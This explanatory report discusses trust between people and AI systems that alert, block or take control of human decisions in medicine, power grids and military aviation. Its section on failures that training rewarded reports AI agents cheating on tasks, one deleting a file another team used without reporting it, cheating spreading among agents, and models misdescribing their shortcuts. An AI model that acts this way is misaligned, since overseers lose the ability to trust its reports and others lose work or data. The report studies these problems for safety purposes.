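# Trust between people and AI systems that oversee human decisions in defence, infrastructure and medicine

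## What it means for an AI system to oversee a human decision

An overseeing AI system reviews a person's decision, or the person's own state, and can alert the person, block the action or take control. This gives it more power than most decision software in hospitals, control rooms and armed forces, which gives advice that a person can accept or reject.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a mild form of AI oversight. While a clinician types up a visit, a program called AI Consult sends the record to a large language model each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The model returns green if no action is needed, yellow for an alert that the clinician may ignore, or red for a warning that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing the visit. In one visit, a red warning helped a clinician spot and remove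 an unnecessary antibiotic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a safety net and stresses that every final decision stays with the clinician. Still, the clinician does not request the review and cannot skip a red warning.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would do harm. Much of the idea comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. The review itself defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Both definitions involve risk, since someone who loses nothing when a system fails has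 no need to trust it.

Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task under the conditions in which people use it. Reliance is whether a person follows the system, adapts its advice or overrules it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they lack the time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a clinician with a full waiting room may accept a warning they doubt because challenging it would take longer, so a log of accepted warnings is a poor measure of trust.

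Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness, from case to case as well as on average. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and add two other properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. The average alone can mislead badly. Suppose a system gives equal numbers of warnings about doses and diagnoses, and is right in 95 per cent of the dose warnings and 55 per cent of the diagnosis warnings. A clinician who expects any warning to have a 75 per cent chance of being right is correct on average, but will still dismiss too many dose warnings and accept too many diagnosis warnings.

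Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these misuse and disuse, and found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

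Parasuraman and Riley had in mind an operator who switches automation on and off at will, a description that fits overseeing systems poorly. Penda's clinicians, for example, cannot switch off the red warning. For them, under-reliance would mean dismissing the warning unread, and over-reliance might mean taking a green tick as proof that the diagnosis is sound. Another term from the 1997 paper, automation "abuse", fits overseeing systems well. It refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

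### Five levels of authority

The levels below rank systems by how much power they have over the person, from least to most. Not every example involves AI.

| Level | What the system does | What the person can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Responds when the person asks | Ignore the advice, or never ask | Medicine: the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician pressed a button |
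| Alert | Signals without a request | Carry on without responding | Infrastructure: a control-room alarm when a power line nears its limit |
| Forced acknowledgement | Halts the work until the person responds | Proceed unchanged after responding | Medicine: AI Consult's red warning |
| Block | Refuses a particular action | Choose a different action | Infrastructure: a railway interlocking, which refuses a route that conflicts with another train's |
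| Takeover | Acts in the person's place | Little or nothing until control returns | Defence: automatic ground collision avoidance, which pulls a fighter up when the pilot is about to hit the ground |

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) draws on the psychology of teams to distinguish advisers, who offer expert help without authority over the other person, from managers, who direct or supervise with authority. On this scale, advice and alerts count as advising, while a block or a takeover is closer to managing, even if it lasts only a few seconds. Forced acknowledgement fits neither role well, because the system requires the clinician's time and attention but has no authority over the prescription.

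Machines have long blocked and overridden human commands. A railway interlocking, for example, blocks unsafe commands using fixed rules that engineers can check against the track layout before the first train runs. A learned model with the same authority will often be right but sometimes wrong in cases that nobody listed beforehand. The people under its authority then have to judge when to believe it, which signallers seldom have to do with an interlocking.

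### When the machine does the checking

Usually the machine does the work and a person supervises it. An autopilot flies while the pilots watch it, or a classifier proposes a target and an officer approves or rejects it. Much of the research on trust developed around this arrangement and considers only people's trust in machines. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the US military's hope of making machines into partners of their operators, but it still uses "trust" to mean the human's confidence in the system.

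When an AI system oversees a human decision, the person acts and the system checks, rather than the reverse. A clinician has already reached a view by the time the system's review arrives, perhaps for reasons that are not in the record. A warning therefore contradicts a judgement, whereas ordinary advice would have helped the clinician form one. The system's errors also affect the person differently, because an unneeded interruption or takeover, called a nuisance intervention, takes time and attention away from sound work. The precision of the alerts is the share that point to a real error.

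An AI system that can override a person also needs some measure of how reliable that person is. AI Consult does not need one, because it works from the patient's record and clinical guidelines and does not override the clinician's decision. A system that may take the controls from a pilot has to prioritise its own output over the pilot's, and its designers need grounds for that. Artificial trust is the machine's estimate of how far it can depend on a given person for a given task. Like human trust, it can be too high, too low or too coarse.

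In bi-directional teaming, person and machine each monitor, correct and adapt to the other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) moved some way towards this idea. It called for research to go beyond transparency and explanation to "directability", each party's ability to influence the other's behaviour, and allowed that an AI system might come to observe and direct its human counterparts. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual trust among the things that make such teams work, and faults an earlier survey for dealing mainly with one-way trust.

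### Lawless's argument and its two accidents

William Lawless, of Paine College in Georgia, makes a blunter case than most for machine intervention. Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, observes that current discussion covers how AI affects people and where people should enter a machine's process, for instance to label data or approve a drone's action, but overlooks the need for a machine to intervene when the human is "dysfunctional". Lawless adds that the technology to do this is available today. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2020) had already discussed authorising machines to override such operators. Both papers place the idea within a theory of teams that borrows from physics. In the 2024 version, good teams waste little energy on their own structure and so have more for their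 output. The theory supplies no rule for when a machine should step in, and Lawless bases the argument on accidents.

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air safety investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. About half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value a crew can select on the A320. He kept the door locked and did not respond to the controllers or the knocking. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout the descent, which took about ten minutes. The ground proximity warning sounded 25 seconds before impact.

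That warning was an alert, and an alert helps only someone who wants to avoid the crash. The National Academies committee cautions against assuming that members of a team share a goal, and Germanwings is a stark example of a case where they did not. A stronger system might have saved the aircraft if it had acted by the last time to decide, the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. Blocking the 100-foot setting would probably not have been enough, because the co-pilot could have flown the descent by hand. Only a takeover would have worked, but it must never override a crew that descends fast for a good reason, such as a loss of cabin pressure. The BEA made eleven recommendations, on pilots' medical evaluation, medical confidentiality, insurance against loss of licence and similar matters, but did not propose that an aircraft should override its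 pilot. Lawless has a point, at least, that the question has been neglected.

The other accident, in which Lawless cites the pilot as a second dysfunctional human, supports the argument less well. On 17 September 2023 a US Marine Corps pilot ejected from an F-35B near Charleston, South Carolina, and the empty jet flew on for 11 minutes and 21 seconds, covering about 64 nautical miles, before it crashed in a rural area. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024) concluded that the cause was pilot error, because the aircraft was flyable, but it also found the pilot qualified and of sound mind and body. The machine had failed first, when an electrical fault in cloud disrupted the displays, the navigation and the radio. The pilot reported that the helmet display went dark three times and that the jet seemed not to respond to a command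 to change from vertical-landing mode back to ordinary flight. The change was under way and the standby instruments were accurate, but the pilot was unsure which instruments to trust and followed the procedure for an aircraft out of control.

In Lee and See's terms, this was a failure of specificity, because the pilot's justified distrust of the helmet display spread to instruments that worked. It is hard to say what a machine should have done. Blocking the ejection would have made the pilot's life depend on electronics in the middle of a fault. A message that the aircraft was under control and still changing mode would have been far less risky, but the pilot would have had to believe it within seconds, after three blackouts. The pilot's record would also have been of little use to an overseeing system, since it showed above-average performance in training and more than 2,800 flying hours,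 but only 32 of those hours were in the F-35B.

Lawless's paper also gives the example of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. The car had trouble classifying the pedestrian, and its human operator may have been distracted. As Lawless reads it, the car and operator were acting independently, so neither made up for the other's failure.

### The dispute over the word "team"

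Some researchers think machines have no place in a "team". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers, J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, whose vision led towards the computer as a tool. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who favours the tool view, argues that the teammate metaphor pushes designers to copy human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman generally wants both high automation and high human control.

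Others object on moral grounds. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) point out in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and suggest that human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and false ones. Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that the phrase hides the people whose labour went into the system, and that someone who seems to be working with a machine is really working with those people at a distance.

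Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that a machine can co-operate with people on an interdependent problem without anyone pretending that it is a person. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports this as the main criticism of the view that AI is a tool. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) adds the practical reason that designers can draw on more than three decades of research on human teamwork, but concedes that current systems are far from meeting the criteria for effective teammates. It is also uncertain how much of that research applies to human-AI teams. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on such teams and found five distinct types, which made them doubt that findings transfer from one type to another.

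Neither "tool" nor "peer" describes an overseeing system well, because the system can refuse its user's command, which a tool does not do, and can take the controls, which a peer does not ordinarily do. "Team" is safe only if it means that person and machine work on the same task and each one's result depends on the other. In this sense, the word does not imply equal status or move any responsibility from people to the machine.

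Anyone who specifies, approves or runs a system that oversees human decisions needs to know why trust goes wrong, on the human side and on the machine's, and what the designer must therefore provide. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way trust goes wrong in decision support, a "fluency trap" that raises people's trust without improving their decisions. Well-calibrated trust will not be enough, because, as the National Academies committee notes, calibration makes no difference when person and machine perform well and badly on the same cases. For example, if both miss the same fracture, knowing how far to trust the machine does not help the patient.

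## Why trust is hard to match to reliability when the machine does the checking

People usually learn how far to trust a machine by using it and seeing how well it performs. This works poorly for a system that oversees their decisions, because they see little evidence of its reliability, and that evidence may not apply to the next case.

### Too few interventions to learn from

A system that steps in only when something is badly wrong will seldom step in. Suppose a controller has seen it intervene 12 times and it was right every time. If each intervention has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 12 correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^12. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent level:

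p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Even after a perfect record, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 5 per cent would take 59 correct interventions in a row, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299. At one intervention a month, 299 would take almost 25 years. No single controller will collect that much experience, though an organisation with many sites could pool its records.

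The calculation also assumes that the controller knows all 12 interventions were right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied people who got no such feedback. They showed 418 members of the UK public 15 AI predictions each about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, along with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. Participants' trust came no closer to the AI's real performance as they saw more predictions. They judged single cases better when they were warned beforehand about a weakness, by being shown how a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could alter the prediction for the same lesion. Clinicians might learn faster than lay people, but a warning like this has an advantage for both groups because it doesn't require waiting for failures at work.

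People do better when they get frequent feedback. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents in quiz tournaments and could see whether the agents' answers were right. Over the rounds in which teams answered with AI suggestions, the share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent. Those players had a new question every few minutes, whereas a controller may wait weeks for the next intervention.

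### Silent agreement

People mostly notice an overseeing system when it raises an alert. When it raises none, either the decision was sound or the system missed an error, and the person cannot tell which. For example, two systems in a clinic might each raise 20 alerts, 15 of them correct, while the first misses 2 errors and the second misses 45. Their alerts look equally good because their precision is the same, but the first system caught 15 of 17 errors and the second only 15 of 60. To tell the two apart, someone would have to review the decisions that drew no alert.

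A log of how people respond to the system has the same gap. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The definition leaves out cases where the two agree, because reliance has no meaning there, but the person and the AI may both be wrong in those cases.

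Penda's AI Consult partly avoids the problem by showing green when it finds nothing to correct. But visible agreement has its own drawback. In the quiz tournaments, teams gave their own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI agents. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team's rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent. Gor and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias and found strong teams especially prone to it. If AI Consult showed green for a wrong diagnosis, a clinician could likewise become slower to listen to a colleague who disagrees.

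### What a prevented action would have led to

When a system blocks an action, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. A pilot whose aircraft automatically pulls up near the ground may be certain they were about to do so anyway, and the flight recording may not show whether they were right.

People can learn more about a system's reliability from alerts than from blocks, because they can ignore an alert and see what happens, but the evidence they get is biased. If a clinician obeys an alert and the patient is fine, the alert may have prevented harm or been needless. If the clinician ignores an alert and the patient is fine, it looks like a false alarm. Clinicians mostly ignore the alerts they already doubt, so they mostly test the ones they find least convincing. They may then conclude that the system is usually wrong, even if nearly all the alerts they obeyed were right. A correct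 alert can also look false by chance. If a dangerous drug combination injures one patient in 50, a clinician who ignores ten correct warnings about it has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no injury.

There is therefore less evidence of whether the system is right as its authority grows. A person who only has to acknowledge a warning can still go ahead, and the result will show who was right, but when the system blocks the action or takes over, no one sees what the person's decision would have led to.

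Gor and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they studied teams that could mute an AI agent to stop it from answering certain quiz questions on the team's behalf. They had to estimate how many points each muted agent would have won or lost. By that estimate, muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than they would have under a policy with perfect foresight. The estimate was possible because quiz questions have fixed answers and points. For a flight or a course of treatment, the nearest substitutes are simulation and expert review, and both involve judgement about what would have happened.

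### Errors that the person and the machine share

A second check helps less when it misses the same dangers as the first. Suppose a person and a machine each miss 10 per cent of dangers. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 per cent of dangers (0.10 × 0.10). If the machine misses half of what the person misses, both miss 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.50).

Out of 1,000 dangers, the person misses 100. The machine catches 90 of those if its errors are independent of the person's, but only 50 if the two tend to miss the same dangers. A test of the machine on its own would show a miss rate of 10 per cent in both cases, so even a person who knows that figure exactly does not know how much protection the machine provides.

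A person and the system overseeing them are likely to make the same errors when both depend on the same evidence. A grid operator and an overseeing system may rely on the same faulty sensor, and a model trained on radiologists' past reports may learn to overlook the same things they do.

Overlapping evidence also affects how a person should combine the machine's view with their own. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this. A worker has to choose between two answers. The worker and the AI each have a set of cues, and the model sums up each set as log-odds: ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI, positive if the cues favour one answer and negative if they favour the other. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Some workers treat the two sets of evidence as independent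 when they are not, an error called correlation neglect. Such a worker decides by the sign of

ℓ_H + β ℓ_A

where β is the worker's trust in the AI. A β of 1 means no discount on the AI's evidence, and a lower β means under-trust. Either way, the worker counts the shared cues twice.

Counting shared cues twice can make a person too confident even when the answer is right. If the worker and the AI are equally capable and half of the AI's cues are shared, a worker who ignores the overlap would put the odds at 8 to 1 when an ideal reasoner would put them at 4 to 1.

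Double-counting can make a worker less accurate with a weaker AI than they would be alone. In the model, this happens when the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is trust, and the AI's capability (how informative its cues are) is below (β + 2λ − 2)/β times the worker's. With an overlap of 0.9, that threshold is 80 per cent of the worker's capability at full trust and 60 per cent at half trust. Under-trust can therefore protect a worker from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, although it also wastes the help of a strong one. The harm can be slight. According to the formula, a worker who is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone would be right 75.3 per cent of the time with an AI half as capable and an overlap of 0.9.

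Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent with help. The workers still gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 per cent, while workers using it scored 85.1 per cent. Llama alone scored 78.7 per cent and workers using it scored 79.5 per cent, a difference too small to show which did better.

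The researchers also simulated a decision rule with calibrated trust. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on each question, whereas the workers could read the answer and judge its reasoning.

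The data support the finding about under-trust much better than the prediction about double-counting. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which the model predicts harm. The data showed that workers did not ignore overlap completely, but not how much of it they noticed. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning. It could be much higher in a control room where everyone reads the same instruments. The paper suggests radiology as another setting for the method, and a measurement there would be more useful to a hospital than one from quiz questions.

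### Updates to the model

Experience with one version of a system may not apply to the next. Suppose eight of the controller's 12 correct interventions came before an update. If the update changed the system's behaviour, only the last four count, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate rises from 22 to 53 per cent.

New models arrive much faster than most people can gain experience with them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A hospital or grid operator can use one version for longer so that its evidence about that version stays valid, but it then misses the improvements in newer ones.

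An update that reduces errors overall can still leave people's trust mismatched to the system's reliability. If the new version makes errors in a kind of case that the old one handled well, people will go on trusting it there when they should not. Someone who learned to distrust a certain warning may also keep dismissing it after the developers have fixed the fault.

### Failures that training rewarded

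The calculation with 12 interventions treats failures as random, but some follow a pattern because training encouraged them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design the training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions that also score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

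Suppose a developer rewards an overseeing system each time a clinician accepts one of its alerts. The system might learn to raise many obvious alerts and stay silent about contested diagnoses, where clinicians often disagree with it. Its acceptance rate would be high, but a clinician could see hundreds of correct alerts without learning how reliable it is in hard cases, and the system would stay silent again whenever similar cases came up.

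Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models and scored each by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Rates can change a lot between versions of a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. These estimates are rough because the test repeats each variant only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

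For someone choosing a model for an overseeing system, these results show that models differ enormously in how readily they take improper shortcuts. They do not measure how often the finished system would fail, because the agents in the test were carrying out tasks, not reviewing a person's decisions, and because a wrong alert can come from misreading an X-ray as easily as from a learned shortcut.

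How often AI agents cheat also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. An oversight system in which several agents share a record could therefore behave differently from the single model that its developer tested.

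An overseeing system's own explanation of why it intervened is weak evidence that the intervention was justified. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts. When the models were asked about this afterwards, their answers described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses an AI monitor to search its test logs for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

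Checking a system's predictions against established data has limits too. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a designer who does not know whether an AI shares the designer's goals, and concludes that such a check cannot stop a misaligned AI from making harmful recommendations. Suppose, for example, that trials have found that half of all patients benefit from a heart procedure, and the AI discovers a marker that splits patients into two equal groups. In the first group 80 per cent benefit, and in the second 20 per cent. An AI that swapped the two figures would still match the known average of 50 per cent, but it would send the wrong patients for the procedure. The check would also miss the swap if it were an honest mistake.

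### Is there always a right answer to calibrate to?

The difficulties so far concern how to learn a system's true reliability, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions no true reliability exists. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the distance, but that does not make the decision a good one. Waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better, and the tool considered neither.

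According to Benk and Sokol, calibrated trust requires someone who can judge whether the AI was correct. It also requires a standard that stays the same, although using an AI may change what a person believes or wants. Finally, the problem must be what decision theorists call "small-world", meaning that the options, aims and possible outcomes are known in advance. In a "large-world" problem, people do not know all the options or outcomes, and may have no way to find out. They accept that calibration is useful in small worlds. In large ones, Benk and Sokol see following the AI as just one way of coping with uncertainty, along with rules, routines and small reversible steps, and think an AI could do more good by helping people work out their aims and options.

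Researchers who apply decision theory to reliance partly answer this by pointing out that a good decision can turn out to be wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast, on a day when it does not rain. Taking it may still have been the best choice given the forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for how little the person could know at the time.

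Researchers usually measure over-reliance by comparing each choice with the correct answer. Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of its disagreements with a person, and the person cannot tell which 10 per cent are wrong. The best policy is to follow the AI every time. The usual method would record every resulting mistake as over-reliance, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

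Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's recommendation and the AI's. Suppose always following whichever of the two is better overall would score 80 points, the ideal decision-maker would score 90, and real people score 82. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as those people do would score 88. Of the 10 points that collaboration could have added, people lost 2 by following the AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 6 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Discrimination loss is close to what Lee and See call poor resolution, and changing people's average level of trust would not repair it.

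An overseeing system partly suits this method because the person acts first, so the log records their decision before the machine could influence it. But the method also requires the outcome of each decision, and when the system blocks the person or takes over, nobody can observe what their decision would have led to.

The reply handles uncertainty about outcomes well, but uncertainty about aims much less well, because the ideal decision-maker needs a known set of options, a way to score results and reliable probabilities. Benk and Sokol rightly answer that the method works only once someone has settled the decision problem. They also find support in a result from Hullman and colleagues: of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 had given participants enough information for any rational person to identify the best choice. Hullman and colleagues take this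 as a reason to design better experiments, whereas Benk and Sokol think that requiring well-defined problems excludes the decisions that matter most.

Later work extends the decision-theoretic approach but does not fully close the gap. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) applies the ideal benchmark to advice given in ordinary language, for instance about whether a treatment will work, but still assumes known probabilities and payoffs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when it is rational to delegate to an AI whose goals and ability are both uncertain, and allows for the AI changing which decisions come up. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a four-tier certificate for single recommendations when nobody knows the right answer. The method gives a language model varied versions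 of the same decision in separate sessions and checks whether the recommendation stays the same. This can reveal that a choice is finely balanced, but it could miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

All three sectors contain decisions of both kinds.

| Sector | Calibration fits: settled aims and a checkable answer | Benk and Sokol's objection fits: open aims or options |
|---|---|---|
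| Medicine | Does this dose exceed the safe limit for the patient's weight and kidney function? | Should a frail patient continue with intensive treatment? |
| Infrastructure | Would opening this breaker overload another power line? | Which districts should lose power first in a long shortage? |
| Defence | Will this aircraft hit the ground unless it climbs? | Is the expected harm to civilians excessive for the military gain? |

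Other decisions fall between the two. Sepsis treatment has settled guidelines for simple cases, but AI advice is weaker in complex ones. Whether a radar contact is hostile has a right answer, but an enemy who learns how the classifier works can change tactics, and last month's accuracy is then a poor guide. The F-35B ejection is also hard to classify. In hindsight the jet was flyable, but by the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the decision should be judged on what the pilot could have concluded at the time.

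Whether people can agree on what counts as an error matters most when a system can block a decision. A pharmacist can check the dose limit to tell whether a system was right to block a prescription as an overdose. But if a system blocked a decision to stop intensive treatment, the doctors and the family might never agree on whether it had made an error, so no error rate measured in testing could justify giving it that power.

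## Choosing how much authority the system has over the person

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, a designer has to decide whether the system should alert the person, force an acknowledgement, block the action or take control. A sensible approach is to find the lowest level of authority that would prevent the harm, then check whether the system is reliable enough to have it. Six criteria are relevant to this choice.

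### Six criteria

The time available can rule out the lower levels of authority. A person has to notice a warning, understand it and act on it. If that takes five seconds and they have only two, even a perfectly accurate alert is useless. When they have hours, they can look again or ask a colleague, so the system rarely needs to do more than make sure they have seen the warning.

Incapacity can rule out the lower levels too. An unconscious person cannot respond to an alert, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. A block helps only if the danger comes from something the person does, so when the danger is a failure to act, such as not pulling out of a dive, only a takeover will work.

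How much authority the system should have depends on whether its intervention can be reversed, as well as whether the person's decision can. Authority is easiest to justify when the person's mistake would be permanent and an unneeded intervention would do little harm. Delaying a command for two minutes while someone checks it is usually harmless, but stopping a surgical robot mid-operation may harm the patient.

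The person and the system often have different information. A clinician has talked to the patient, while a terrain map shows a hill that the pilot can't see through cloud. If the person regularly has decisive information that never reaches the system, they should be able to override it.

The system also needs a way to detect when its inputs are wrong, such as comparing independent sensors. Good results on the other five criteria cannot make up for failing this one, because a system that takes over based on a false reading can create a danger where there was none.

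Finally, the designer has to compare error rates, and the comparison should cover only the cases where person and system disagree, since authority makes no difference in the others. Suppose that in a yes-or-no decision the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the system 2 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

person wrong, system right: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049

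system wrong, person right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

The system is right in 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019), or about 72 per cent, of the disagreements. It makes fewer than half as many errors as the person, but if its decision always prevailed, it would still wrongly overrule them in about 28 per cent of disagreements.

The table applies the criteria to three invented cases.

| Criterion | Medicine: a doctor is about to send home a patient with chest pain | Infrastructure: a grid operator is about to switch on a line that a repair crew has earthed | Defence: a fighter is diving and its pilot is not pulling up |
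|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes or hours | None once the switch closes | A few seconds |
| Incapacity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Quite possible |
| Reversibility | The hospital can call the patient back, though perhaps too late | An accident could kill; a refused command costs minutes | A crash is final; a pull-up lasts seconds |
| Information | The doctor has examined the patient | The system has the position of every earthing switch | The system has the terrain and the flight path |
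| Checking its own inputs | Poor: it relies on what the doctor typed | Good, if separate contacts report each position | Good, if independent sensors agree |
| Who is usually right when they disagree | Unclear in hard cases | The system | The system, if it waits until the last moment |
| Suitable level | Forced acknowledgement | Block | Takeover |

The doctor should have to look at a warning about something such as an abnormal blood test, but a block would keep a patient in hospital based on a record that the doctor wrote. A block suits the grid operator's case because one action is dangerous and not taking it is safe. If the operator thinks the indicator is faulty, someone at the site can check the switch and release the block. Some hospitals similarly block certain prescriptions. Automatic train braking has to be a takeover because a train keeps moving if nobody acts.

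### Why warnings did not save enough pilots

The best documented takeover system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and hands control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014, after three decades of development.

Auto GCAS addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. Pilots may be distracted, lose their sense of which way is up, or faint when a tight manoeuvre drains blood from the brain. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that these crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

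Engineers first tried to stop aircraft from flying into the ground by warning pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a study by Niedober, Ho and colleagues of the engineers behind Auto GCAS, credits these warnings with greatly reducing such accidents in aviation. But when a US defence safety council examined fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06, it found that their accident rate of this kind had not changed despite numerous warning systems. False alarms led pilots to switch the warnings off. Pilots could also misread a real warning or carry out the escape badly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

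A crash in Nevada on 4 April 2018 shows how little time there can be to act. An F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, was practising a manoeuvre in which the pilot flew upside down for about 22 seconds and then pulled into a descending half-loop. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pull reached more than eight times the force of gravity, and the pilot fainted. The jet was then about 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at 38,500 feet per minute. At that dive angle, F-16 procedures require pilots to begin recovery above 2,300 feet, and the jet passed that height about two seconds later. The pilot began moving the controls again one second before impact, about three seconds too late.

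### Why protection comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three principles, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The safety system ranks avoiding the ground last among its priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from an open-source project that builds similar software, explains what this order means in practice. If the system cannot verify that its sensors give the aircraft's true attitude (which way it is pointing and tilting), it does not intervene, because a pull "up" based on a wrong attitude could fly the jet into the ground. It also stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.

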